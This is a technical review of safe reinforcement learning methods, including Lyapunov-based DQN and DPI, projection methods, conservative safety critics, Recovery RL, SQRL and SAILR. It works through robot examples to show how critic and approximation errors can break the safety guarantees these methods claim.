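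Safe DQN and safe DPI extend the method to unknown and large problems. To learn reward values, safe DQN (for deep Q-network) uses the value of the best permitted action at the next state, while safe DPI (for policy iteration) uses the value of the current policy's action. Both handle safety in much the same way, and both depart from Proposition 1 in three places.

Chow and colleagues first replace L with two neural networks, one that predicts future cost and one that predicts how many steps remain. The proposition assumes that both predictions are exact. The allowance η is computed from the predictions at the starting state, so an error there affects the condition at every state. If the cost network predicts 12 bumps for a policy that really has 15, the method distributes 13 bumps of budget when only 10 are available. If the cost prediction is correct but the second network predicts 160 steps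 for an episode that lasts 200, the 10 available bumps become an allowance of 0.0625 per step, which adds up to 12.5 over the episode. Chow and colleagues take 10 gradient steps after each training episode and replace the baseline policy every 50 episodes, so the networks get 500 gradient steps to learn the cost and duration of each new policy.

The second departure is that the algorithm no longer checks the condition at every state. It solves the linear program only for a batch of states, so it gets good action probabilities for those states and none for the rest.

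The methods use distillation to get a policy for all states. They train a policy network to reproduce the linear program's answers on the batch and rely on it to generalise. The network may be wrong at new states, and it isn't exact even on the batch. Suppose the old policy always steers away from a shelf, and driving straight on has a cost advantage of 2. An allowance of 0.05 lets the robot drive straight on with probability 2.5%. If the trained network makes that probability 5%, the expected cost advantage is 0.1, twice the allowance. This would still be an excellent fit by the standard used in distillation, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence it minimises is only about 0.002 here, out of a maximum of 0.69.

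Chow and colleagues say that safe DPI preserves properties such as safety during training, "assuming the function approximations (for both value and policy) have low errors", but they don't say how low the errors must be.

### How errors add up over an episode

Neither paper on these methods by Chow and his co-authors includes an error term, but the proof is easy to adapt. Suppose the inequality fails by up to e at each step, so that c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) + e. Suppose also that the program underestimates the old policy's cost by b, so that L(s₀) may be as high as d + b. Each link in the chain of inequalities now adds an e, and over T steps the result is

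J_C(π′) ≤ d + b + eT

With a limit of 5 and a horizon of 200 steps, an e of 0.025 doubles the permitted cost to 10, even if b is zero.

Even a reasonably accurate critic can produce an error of that size. If each of its predictions is off by at most w, the check at a state can be wrong by up to 2w times the total variation distance between the two policies. If w is half a bump and the update moves 2.5% of the probability, the error can reach 2 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.025. This is a worst case, and in practice errors of opposite sign will partly cancel. But, as with CPO, the program tends to select choices whose cost the critic underestimates.

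Exact Lyapunov methods need no trust region, but with a learned critic the possible error at each state grows with the size of the policy update, so small updates help here too.

The term eT uses the largest error at every step, but the proof needs only the average error over the states that the new policy visits. If the inequality fails by 0.025 in a tenth of the robot's steps, the bound rises by 0.5 rather than 5. However, when the program checks the inequality, there is no data on which states the new policy visits.

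### Continuous actions lead back to CPO

A robot that sets a steering angle has infinitely many actions, so the linear program at each state no longer works. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses policy gradients, which improve a policy by small changes to its network's weights. The Lyapunov condition can be imposed either on the weights or on each action.

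Their first method, parameter projection, uses a Taylor expansion to replace the left side of the condition at each state with a linear function of the weights. This still leaves one constraint for each of infinitely many states. Constraining only the worst state would reduce these to one, but Chow and colleagues expect the maximum to make gradient descent unstable because it isn't differentiable. They instead average both sides of the constraint over sampled states.

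With a constant allowance, the averaged condition reads

J_C(π) + (linear forecast of the change in total cost) ≤ d

This is CPO's linearised constraint. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method contains CPO "minus the line search" as a special case, and they use this version to represent CPO in their experiments. The original Lyapunov argument did not need a forecast based on the states the old policy visits, but averaging reintroduces that forecast.

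They justify averaging the Lyapunov condition by comparing it with the average KL divergence in the trust region of Schulman and colleagues. Corollary 2 of Achiam and colleagues supports using the average KL divergence, but no corresponding theorem covers an average of the Lyapunov condition. A small counterexample, not from the paper, shows that no such theorem can hold in general.

Suppose the warehouse has two states, a hall and a storeroom. Episodes last 200 steps and the limit is 5 bumps. At every step, the old policy goes to the storeroom with probability 1% and to the hall otherwise. It always drives slowly and never hits anything, so the whole budget is unused and the allowance is 5/200 = 0.025 per step. The new policy drives fast in the storeroom, which causes one bump per step, and it goes there half the time.

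| | Expected cost advantage | Share of steps, old policy | Share of steps, new policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| Storeroom | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Average cost advantage | | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Weighted by how often the old policy visits each state, the new policy's average cost advantage is 0.01, so it easily passes the averaged check. Its true cost is 0.5 × 200 = 100 bumps, 20 times the limit. It would have failed the original condition in the storeroom, where its cost advantage of 1 is 40 times the allowance. Going to the storeroom more often has zero cost advantage itself, because the old policy was perfectly safe there.

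A single training update is unlikely to change a policy this much, because parameter projection also penalises KL divergence. But this protection depends on the penalty's weight, which Chow and colleagues treat as a setting to tune. CPO's bound on the violation assumes a fixed cap on KL divergence, so it can't be used to calculate in advance how far this method might exceed the limit. A smaller change could also break the limit, since a new policy that spent only 3% of its steps in the storeroom would have 6 bumps.

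### Correcting each action

The second method, action projection, adds a safety layer at the output of the policy network. At each state the new policy visits, the layer replaces the network's action with the closest action that meets the Lyapunov condition. Because this method applies a check at every visited state, it stays closer to the proof than parameter projection does.

The check itself is approximate. Besides relying on a learned cost critic, the layer linearises the condition in the action. Let a_π be the old policy's action, a_θ the proposed action, and g the gradient of the critic's predicted cost with respect to the action, taken at a_π. The layer requires

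gᵀ(a − a_π) ≤ η

If the proposed action breaks this inequality, the layer moves the action back along g until the two sides are equal. With a single constraint, the correction has a simple formula, so the program can train the policy and the layer together.

A linear approximation of the cost can be very inaccurate. Suppose the old policy drives down the middle of an aisle, and veering to either side makes a bump more likely. Going straight has the lowest cost, so the slope of the cost there is zero. The linear condition becomes 0 ≤ η, which holds for every steering angle, and the layer lets the robot steer into a shelf. The most cautious starting policies are especially prone to this failure, because the cost gradient is zero at the action a cost-minimising policy chooses whenever that action lies strictly between the extremes. Chow and colleagues suggested this kind of starting policy in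 2018.

Projection also creates a storage problem. The layer needs the old policy's action, but the old policy had a safety layer too, which needed the policy before it. Sikchi and colleagues point out that the memory required therefore grows with every update. They note that the method avoids this by distilling each projected policy into a plain network, but they found that errors from distillation led to frequent violations. They reimplemented the method because the original code was unavailable, so some of the errors may come from their version.

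### Safeguards for bad updates

In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues say that their methods keep every policy safe during training, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". Their appendix suggests two remedies for those errors. When a policy is infeasible, a safeguard update ignores reward and only reduces cost, much like CPO's recovery step. The other remedy is to tighten the cost limit from d to d(1 − δ), where δ is a safety margin between 0 and 1.

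The bound d + b + eT shows how large the margin would have to be. With a limit of 5, a horizon of 200 steps and an accurate estimate of the old policy's cost, a margin of 20% covers errors of up to 0.005 per step. The paper gives no rule for choosing δ and treats the use of safeguard updates as another setting to tune.

Sikchi and colleagues suspected that such recovery steps, rather than the constrained updates, accounted for most of the safety of both CPO and action projection. To test this, they built BACKTRACK, a method that relies only on recovery steps. It maximises reward alone when the current policy is safe and minimises cost alone when the policy is unsafe. They ran all three methods on 12 simulated robot tasks and measured the share of policies during training that were unsafe. Averaged over the tasks, this share was 46% for BACKTRACK, 37% for CPO and 33% for action projection,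 compared with nearly 100% for an algorithm without constraints.

Recovery alone accounts for most of the improvement over unconstrained training, and it works only after a policy has broken the limit. The paper's conclusion that recovery is enough to explain the performance of the other two methods goes a bit too far, since on one task 79% of policies were unsafe with BACKTRACK and only 23% with action projection.

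### Which premises later variants address

Sikchi and colleagues' method, LBPO, targets errors in the critic. It replaces the condition at each state with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the predicted extra cost approaches η. A parameter β sets how early the penalty takes effect, so a higher β keeps the policy further from the boundary and leaves more room for error. On the 12 tasks, only about 4% of LBPO's policies were unsafe. When they estimated the critic from fewer samples in a toy problem, violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection but much less for LBPO.

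LBPO's barrier is weaker in the code than in the formula, because the code linearises the objective around the current policy. At that point, the predicted extra cost is zero and the slope of the barrier is β/η times the slope of the cost. The update therefore applies an ordinary cost penalty with weight β/η, and only the trust region stops it from stepping past the boundary. The penalty is still useful because its weight rises as the budget runs out. With β = 0.005, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.05 when 10 units of budget are left and 5 when 0.1 is left.

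LBPO still depends on the other premises. It averages over states that the old policy visits, and its barrier is undefined unless the current policy is under the limit. Sikchi and colleagues obtained their starting policies by training on cost alone. On one task, even this training failed to produce a safe policy, and about a third of LBPO's policies on that task were unsafe.

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, address the need for a feasible starting policy and the behaviour of networks at unfamiliar states. In their grid-world tests, safe DQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training. They add several networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data, to predict the probability of a violation over the next few steps. Disagreement among the networks suggests that a state is unlike the training data.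 The agent chooses its action by weighing the average prediction against the disagreement.

This may well prevent violations, but the Lyapunov proof no longer applies to the agent. The proof covers a policy that satisfies the inequality, whereas this agent takes the action that the prediction networks select. Jeddi and colleagues still rely on safe DQN to guarantee safety during exploration, but they drop the feasible starting policy that its guarantee depends on. They prove nothing about the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

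Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still list both problems as open: reducing the dependence on a safe starting policy, and keeping a Lyapunov condition valid when networks approximate it and the agent meets new states. They warn that a learned Lyapunov function may satisfy its condition only on the kind of data seen in training. They add that the set of permitted actions can be empty, and that projecting actions can bias the gradients used for learning.

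One older method in their review covers the states between the samples. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) use a Lyapunov function in its original sense, to show that a system returns to a safe region, so their guarantee concerns stability, not expected cost. They check on a grid of states that the function falls at each step, and assume a limit on how fast the relevant quantities can change from one state to the next. If the function falls by a large enough margin at every grid point, it must fall everywhere in between. They use a statistical model of the system's dynamics to get error bounds for what the agent hasn't yet learned.

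The method still requires a safe initial policy, and the grid becomes unmanageable in large problems. The navigation robot in Chow and colleagues' 2019 experiments observes 68 numbers at each step. Even two grid points per number would give about 3 × 10²⁰ states to check.

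## Conservative safety critics: a failure bound that depends on the critic's error

An agent can learn from its own failures which actions to avoid, instead of checking a condition at every state. A safety critic is a network that predicts the probability of failure after a given action, and the agent refuses any action whose predicted probability is too high. The proof in *Learning to be Safe* (2020), an early paper on this idea, assumes that the critic has learned the true failure probability of every action the agent has experienced. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead train the critic to overestimate this probability and include the critic's error in their theorem.

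In their setting, the cost is 1 when the agent fails, such as when the robot falls down the loading-dock stairs, and the episode then ends. The robot's expected undiscounted cost is therefore the probability of a fall, and the cost limit d is the highest acceptable probability. A typical limit in their experiments is 0.03.

### Training a critic to overestimate danger

The training rule comes from a method for learning rewards. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try an action to find out whether its predicted value is too high. Their remedy pushes down the predicted value of the actions the policy would choose. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign, which pushes up the predicted danger of those actions. Their critic minimises

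½ · (mean squared prediction error) − α · (mean Q_C of the policy's actions − mean Q_C of the stored actions)

where Q_C(s,a) is the predicted failure probability, the stored actions are those the agent took earlier in training, and α sets the strength of the push.

If the critic were a table with one entry per state and action, a little calculus would give the minimum exactly. Each prediction would equal its ordinary training target plus

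α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

where β(a|s) is the action's share of the stored data at that state. This correction is positive for actions that the policy takes more often than the data does, and negative for the rest. Averaged over the policy's own actions, it is never negative.

Suppose the robot is at the top of the stairs, where cutting the corner leads to a fall 8% of the time and steering away never does. It cut the corner in half of the stored data, but its current policy does so only 40% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value in the paper, the predictions are:

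| | True risk | Correction | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the corner | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Steer away | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average over the policy's actions | 0.032 | +0.02 | 0.052 |

The critic overestimates the policy's average risk, as intended, but it ranks the dangerous action as the safer one because the policy has started to avoid that action. A neural network would smooth these corrections over similar states, so the reversal may be rarer in practice, but the theory does not rule it out.

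Kumar and colleagues say that their bound holds for the average and not for each action. They also prove a much looser bound for each action at the states in the data, using a simpler rule without the term for stored actions. On three simulated tasks, the simpler rule underestimated the policy's return by 151, 23 and 157, compared with 43, 11 and 7 for the rule that includes the term. In the stairs example, the simpler rule would add 0.4 to the estimated risk of cutting the corner and 0.6 to that of steering away, so the critic would reject both.

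The paper's main proofs also assume that the critic can represent any set of values exactly. The paper extends the averaged bound to linear models and to a restricted class of neural networks, but leaves a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

### The bound, term by term

The agent consults the critic before every step. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if

Q_C(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)(d − Ĵ)

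where Ĵ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous epoch, the last round of data collection. Otherwise it draws again. This is a demanding test. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003, so the predicted risk of an action must be at most 0.03%.

After each epoch comes a policy update, based on CPO's trust-region problem with the critic's cost advantages in place of the true ones. By Lemma 1 of the paper, the new policy π′ satisfies, with high probability,

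J_C(π_k) + L(π′) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1−γ)

The left side is CPO's forecast of the new policy's cost. The sampling error ζ is the difference between the measured failure rate Ĵ and the true one. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's average cost advantage (it is unrelated to the Δ in CPO's cost shaping). Since the program holds the estimated cost under the limit, any overestimate means the true cost is lower still. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so overestimation lowers the bound by Δ/(1−γ).

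Theorem 1 adds the trust-region excess from CPO's own bound, which covers the error in the forecast:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)²

This theorem improves on those for CPO and the Lyapunov methods because it includes both sampling error and the critic's error. But the proof assumes that Δ is positive, so the critic's error can only lower the bound. If the critic instead underestimates the average advantage by 0.001, the same term adds 0.1 to the bound, more than three times the limit of 0.03.

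Bharadhwaj and colleagues also misstate the size of the sampling error, ζ, which they give as at most a constant divided by the number of samples, N. The average of N independent episodes has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N. For a policy that fails 3% of the time, that standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points with 100 episodes and 0.17 with 10,000. The 1/N bound is probably a slip, because their proof of a later theorem uses the square root. Correcting it doesn't change the form of Theorem 1, but ζ then shrinks much more slowly as N grows.

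A more serious problem is that the paper interprets J_C as the probability of failure, but the proof uses discounted sums. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 300 of the paper's 500-step episodes has a weight of only 0.049, so a policy that failed at that step in 61% of episodes would have a discounted cost of 0.03 and meet the limit.

### Actions the critic never approved

The proof of Lemma 1 uses the fact that every action in the collected episodes passed the test, so its predicted risk was at most the threshold, (1 − γ)(d − Ĵ). The advantage of an action is its predicted risk minus the policy's average risk in that state. Since that average can't be negative, the advantage is also at most the threshold. The proof then averages this inequality over the actions of the new policy.

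Those are different actions, because the test filtered the old policy's proposals. Suppose the old policy proposes cutting the corner 5% of the time and the critic rejects it every time. The update can still raise that share to 10%, and nothing in the collected episodes suggests the critic would approve.

The lemma can be repaired if the update solves its constrained problem exactly, as Theorem 1 assumes. The inequality that the proof needs is then one of the problem's own constraints, so the threshold test is unnecessary. But the program instead puts a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost and adjusts the multiplier gradually, so a single update may exceed the limit. A line search shortens the step until the KL divergence is small enough, but unlike CPO's, it doesn't check the cost.

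The filter also distorts the measured failure rate. If the policy alone would fail in 10% of episodes and the filter prevents nine out of ten of those failures, the program records a rate of 1%, but Lemma 1 requires the cost of the policy without the filter. Running more episodes would only measure the filtered rate more precisely.

Sometimes no action passes, especially when the policy has recently failed more often than the limit allows. The algorithm in the paper would then keep drawing actions forever, so the program stops after 100 attempts and takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, even if it is above the threshold. If the limit is 0.03 and 5% of the last epoch's episodes ended in failure, the threshold is 0.01 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.0002. True risks are never negative, so an accurate critic would reject every action, and only actions whose risk the critic underestimates can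 pass. The threshold is zero in the first epoch because the algorithm initially sets Ĵ equal to d.

Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk out of 100 is a sensible emergency rule, but it also tends to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If all 100 actions were equally dangerous and the critic's errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest prediction would on average be 2.5 standard deviations too low. The effect is smaller when errors are similar for similar actions, as they tend to be.

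Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede in their appendix that the program violates the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, though they report that the guarantee holds for most of the run. They attribute the failures that occur even with a limit of zero mainly to network error, "which we cannot account for precisely in the theoretical results".

### How much overestimation the proof needs

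Theorem 1 keeps the new policy under the limit only if the credit for overestimation covers both the sampling error and the trust-region excess. That requires

Δ > √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ) + (1−γ)ζ

ε is again the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy at any state. Nobody can compute it before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues substitute an upper bound of 2. They do not work out what the condition then requires. The figures below are this report's calculations from their formulas and settings.

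With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and KL step of 0.01, and no sampling error, Δ must exceed 2 × 0.1414 × 0.99/0.01, or about 28. If predicted and true failure probabilities both lie between 0 and 1, predicted and true advantages lie between −1 and 1 and can differ by at most 2. The condition therefore requires an error 14 times the largest possible. Based on this cap alone, the condition could be met only with a KL step of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ or less, which is 200 times smaller than the paper's.

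Even that limit on Δ is too loose. An advantage is measured against the old policy's average, so if the new policy barely differs from the old one, its expected advantage is close to zero whatever the critic predicts. Adding 0.5 to every predicted risk, for example, would not change any advantage. The expected advantage, predicted or true, is at most the total variation distance between the policies, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(δ/2) on average. Δ can therefore be at most twice that, or √(2δ).

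| KL step δ | Overestimate needed | Largest possible overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 28 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.00005 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 0.28 | 0.0014 |

Both columns are proportional to √δ, so the required value is always 198 times the largest possible value, and no step size satisfies the condition at this discount factor.

The condition fails largely because ε is set to its upper bound of 2, while the true value is usually much smaller. With the true ε, the condition can be met if ε is below (1−γ)/γ, or about 0.01. For example, if no state had an expected advantage above 0.001, an overestimate of 0.014 would be enough at the paper's KL step. A cautious critic might well achieve that, but confirming it would require knowing the true advantages at every state.

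Bharadhwaj and colleagues also convert the required overestimate into a minimum value for α. Their formula contains a constant that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, another from the sampling bound, and a maximum over states. Without the sampling terms, which only raise the minimum, it is the required overestimate divided by a measure of how much the policy changed in the previous update. For small changes, this measure is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.02 here. The minimum α is then about 28/0.02 = 1,400, and smaller steps make it larger. The experiments used 0.5, and results were nearly the same with 0.05 and 5. These values are all far below the minimum, so the agents were not safer because α satisfied the condition in the proof.

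### Total failures and the speed of learning

Theorem 3 concerns the total number of failures during training. If the limit d shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts updates, then the total after T steps is at most proportional to

√(|S|·|A|·T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The total would grow more slowly than T, so failures would become rarer and rarer.

A robot with continuous sensor readings and steering angles has infinitely many states and actions, which makes the bound infinite. Rounding doesn't help much, because even ten sensor readings with ten levels each and ten possible actions give 10¹¹ state-action pairs. There can't be more failures than steps, so if the unknown constant is 1, a bound of √(10¹¹·T) is informative only once T exceeds 10¹¹ steps, or 200 million episodes of 500 steps. The bound shrinks through repeated visits to the same state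 and action, and a robot with continuous readings may never see exactly the same state twice.

The theorem also has a problem in small, finite environments. Its proof drops the trust-region excess by assuming that the credit for overestimation is at least as large, but no step size satisfies this condition when ε is set to 2. Without that assumption, each update can add a fixed amount to the bound on total failures, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of updates.

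According to Theorem 2, the safety constraint hardly slows learning. The extra term in the convergence rate is proportional to the average Lagrange multiplier over training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum of the multipliers is bounded because the multiplier strictly decreases. But a multiplier is supposed to rise when the cost is over the limit. Even a multiplier that only decreases can settle at a positive value, as expected when the limit reduces the achievable reward, and then the extra term never vanishes.

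### Why caution may help without a proof

There is still a good reason to bias a safety critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) contrasts a safety critic with a reward critic, whose errors do little harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A safety critic also has to predict the level of risk accurately, because the program compares its prediction with a fixed limit. If it underestimates every risk by 0.1, it may still rank all the actions correctly while approving dangerous ones.

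Without correction, the critic's errors tend to make the policy less safe, because policy updates favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that the critic then learns from its own low predictions and passes the error on to earlier states. They argue that overestimation is useful in high-cost regions because it discourages exploration there, and they found underestimated costs in both CPO and a multiplier method. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counters the same bias by training several critics and raising the predicted cost where they disagree. This adds caution where the predictions are uncertain, whereas the rule of Bharadhwaj and colleagues adds it where the policy has moved away from the stored data.

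*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) independently compared ways of training a safety critic on two simple control problems, a particle on a line and a car with constant speed, for which the safe states are known exactly. The conservative critic was consistently worse at separating safe from unsafe states than the plain critic from *Learning to be Safe*, although the experimenters tuned both. They chose an α of 0.01, the smallest they tried. The result may exaggerate the weakness, because the data came from a random policy while the critics had to judge the best possible safety policy. That mismatch is much larger than the one between successive policies in training.

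Too much caution can also hinder learning. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the weight of a similar safety penalty in two simulated tasks. Weights of 0 and 0.1 often led to policies that broke the limit, while a weight of 10 kept the agent from learning to earn reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues expect the same problem with their method, since a critic that greatly overestimates risk would reject every action.

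If we knew the critic's maximum error, we could calculate how much caution to add. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves, for a related method, that if the critic's error is at most some amount at every state and action, tightening the safety threshold by a margin of that amount keeps optimistic errors from letting unsafe actions through. This requires a bound that holds for each action, which the averaged rule of Bharadhwaj and colleagues doesn't provide and nobody has for a typical deep network. The experiments in *Safe Score Matching* use a margin of zero.

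## Recovery policies that rely on a learned estimate of danger

When a safety critic rejects an action, the agent still has to do something. In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, it draws again from the same policy, which may not produce a safer action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a second policy only to get the agent out of danger.

### Two policies and a switch

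Training starts with examples of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these for their navigation tasks by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper has to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. The data for this task contain 20,000 steps, 363 of which violate the constraint.

From these data the program trains a critic, Q_risk(s,a), to predict the discounted probability of a future violation, and a recovery policy that looks for actions with a low predicted risk. Learning the task then repeats four steps:

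1. The task policy, which learns from reward alone, proposes an action.
2. If Q_risk for that action is at most a threshold ε, the agent carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the agent carries out an action from the recovery policy.
4. The program updates the critic and both policies with the result.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the program records the task policy's proposed action with the actual outcome. For example, if the task policy proposes cutting the corner at the stairs and the recovery policy steers away, the task policy learns that its proposal leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy would never learn what follows from its rejected proposals. In the block-lifting task, it rarely succeeded without the relabelling.

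### The conditional behind the method

Thananjeyan and colleagues do not prove a safety theorem and list formal guarantees as future work. They argue that switching to the recovery policy π_rec keeps the agent away from likely violations if the critic "is correct and executing π_rec reduces its value", but training ensures neither condition.

The critic minimises squared error, which penalises a prediction 0.1 too low as much as one 0.1 too high, although only the first lets a dangerous action through. The program trains two critics and uses the higher prediction. This favours caution, like the conservative training in the previous section, but does not bound the error.

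It is also unclear which critic would be correct, because Q_risk estimates the risk of the combined policy, which itself uses Q_risk to decide when to switch. One of the paper's navigation tasks uses a risk discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. Suppose that, with these settings, the robot is in an aisle where ordinary driving never causes a collision, while the recovery policy reverses into a shelf half the time and otherwise reaches permanent safety. A critic that predicts zero risk for driving on leaves the task policy in control, so its prediction is correct.

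A second critic is also exactly right. It predicts a risk of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for reversing. For driving on, it predicts 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, because the recovery policy would take over one step later. Since 0.32 is above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over immediately, and the robot crashes half the time in an aisle where it was safe.

A recovery policy that perfectly minimised predicted risk would drive on, which rules out the second critic. A trained network may not minimise it perfectly, and the program checks only the predicted risk of the task policy's proposed action against the threshold. It carries out the recovery action whatever its predicted risk.

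The success rate of a learned recovery policy seems to depend heavily on the robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026) replayed recovery from the states that had triggered it, using one training run for each robot and method. On a simulated four-legged ant, recovery succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a variant without the mechanism that steers the main policy towards states where recovery works. With or without that mechanism, recovery succeeded about 100% of the time on a second simulated robot and about 97% on a third.

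### How discounting hides distant danger

Even with an exact critic, an action that makes a violation certain can be allowed because its predicted risk is below the threshold. The critic discounts risk by a factor of γ per step, so a certain violation k steps ahead has a predicted risk of γ^k. With γ = 0.8, a certain violation 20 steps ahead has a predicted risk of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, far below any threshold in the paper.

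The settings of Thananjeyan and colleagues for their version without a learned model of the environment imply the distances in the last column:

| Task | Risk discount | Threshold | A certain violation passes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First navigation task | 0.80 | 0.30 | 6 steps away |
| Second navigation task | 0.65 | 0.20 | 4 steps away |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3 steps away |
| Lifting a block | 0.75 | 0.25 | 5 steps away |
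| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.35 | 7 steps away |
| Surgical robot with a camera | 0.55 | 0.05 | 6 steps away |

Suppose the warehouse robot needs more than ten steps to stop. With the settings in the first row, the action that makes a collision certain ten steps later scores 0.11, so the robot takes it. The score first exceeds the threshold five steps before impact, when it reaches 0.33. If braking then delays the collision by two steps, the score falls to 0.21. Both conditions hold, because the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the score, but the robot still hits the shelf.

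The same settings also permit a steady risk. If every step has a 10% chance of a collision, the discounted risk is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, which is under the threshold. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one collision is 99.5%.

With no discounting, Q_risk would be the true probability of a violation. But in the paper's plots, a high discount factor spreads predicted risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states are hard to tell apart. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore tuned the discount factor and threshold for each task.

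They also found that the recovery policy, again without a learned model, was already active in 95% of violations in the basic block-lifting task and 83% in the maze. They conclude that the critic predicted these violations but the recovery policy failed to prevent them. However, their count also attributes violations to the recovery policy when the critic triggers it too late, as we would expect with these discounts. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active when violations occurred, so the critic failed to predict any of them.

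### A theorem that assumes the critic is exact

*Learning to be Safe* does offer a theorem. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), filters actions by predicted risk instead of using a recovery policy. The agent first learns a safety critic, which predicts that risk, in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. On the real task, it samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

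According to the theorem, every policy met while learning the new task has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. The paper makes four assumptions for this analysis, "but not in our experiments":

- The critic is exact for every action experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The earlier training data cover the states and actions of the new task.
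- Every state that is not itself a failure has an action with some chance of leading to another such state.

If the critic is exact for the filtered policy, most of the result follows directly, because every permitted action has a risk below the threshold and so does their average. But the last assumption doesn't ensure that a permitted action exists. If the robot is skidding and every action has a 50% chance of a crash, the second and fourth assumptions both hold. With the paper's default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, each action scores at least 0.35, so the filter rejects them all.

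The program also computes the critic's training targets by sampling future actions from the unfiltered policy rather than the filtered one, because an untrained critic would otherwise reject most safe actions. The targets use the transition probabilities of the first setting, but the environment can change. In one experiment, the new task has 25% more friction under a walking robot's feet. A critic that was exact before the change would generally be wrong after it.

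Discounting causes the same problem in SQRL as in Recovery RL, since a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.08, which is low enough to pass as safe. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* compared SQRL's critic with exactly known safe states and found that it identified most of them correctly, but that its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

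### An intervention rule whose bound includes the error

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare each proposed action with what a backup policy μ would do. Their method, SAILR, intervenes when

Q(s,a) − Q(s,μ) > η

where Q estimates the discounted failure probability if the backup takes over after the action, Q(s,μ) is its average over the backup's own actions, and η is the extra risk allowed at each step.

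This rule avoids pointless interventions when the backup can't help. If the robot is already sliding down the stairs, every action has an advantage close to zero, so SAILR leaves the task policy in control, whereas a fixed limit on Q would hand control to the backup for as long as the slide lasts. The backup needs to be safe only from the starting state.

The estimate Q need not be exact. Wagener and colleagues define an error σ such that, at every safe state and for every action,

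Q(s,a) + σ ≥ c(s) + γ · E[Q(s′,μ)]

A cautious Q can satisfy this with σ = 0. Otherwise, σ measures how far the estimate may fall short of the cost now plus the estimated risk from the next state. The policy that results from the intervention rule then satisfies

J_C ≤ Q(s₀,μ) + (σ + η)/(1−γ)

The proof resembles the Lyapunov chain of inequalities, with Q(s,μ) as the budget. At each step the agent can exceed its budget by up to η because of the threshold and up to σ because of the estimate. The discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so the total excess is at most (η + σ)/(1−γ). This bound applies to any task policy, however badly trained.

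Unlike the conditional in *Recovery RL*, this theorem quantifies the effect of errors in the critic. If an otherwise suitable Q is off by at most w at every state and action, σ grows by (1+γ)w. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.01, the bound on the failure probability rises by 1.99, so a critic that is accurate to within one percentage point everywhere can still give a vacuous bound. Keeping the increase below 0.01 requires w to be at most 0.00005.

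SAILR also trains the task policy to be safe without the backup. During training, an intervention counts as the end of the episode for the task policy and incurs a penalty. Wagener and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal policy for this altered problem is nearly as safe without intervention as with it. The proof requires every state with a blocked action to also have a permitted one. The advantage rule ensures this because it always permits the action with the lowest estimated risk.

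In one experiment, they instead used a simple rule based on the predicted height of part of a running robot. The robot never violated the constraint in training but was consistently unsafe once they removed the backup. They suspect the rule sometimes blocked every action.

### Recovery with known dynamics

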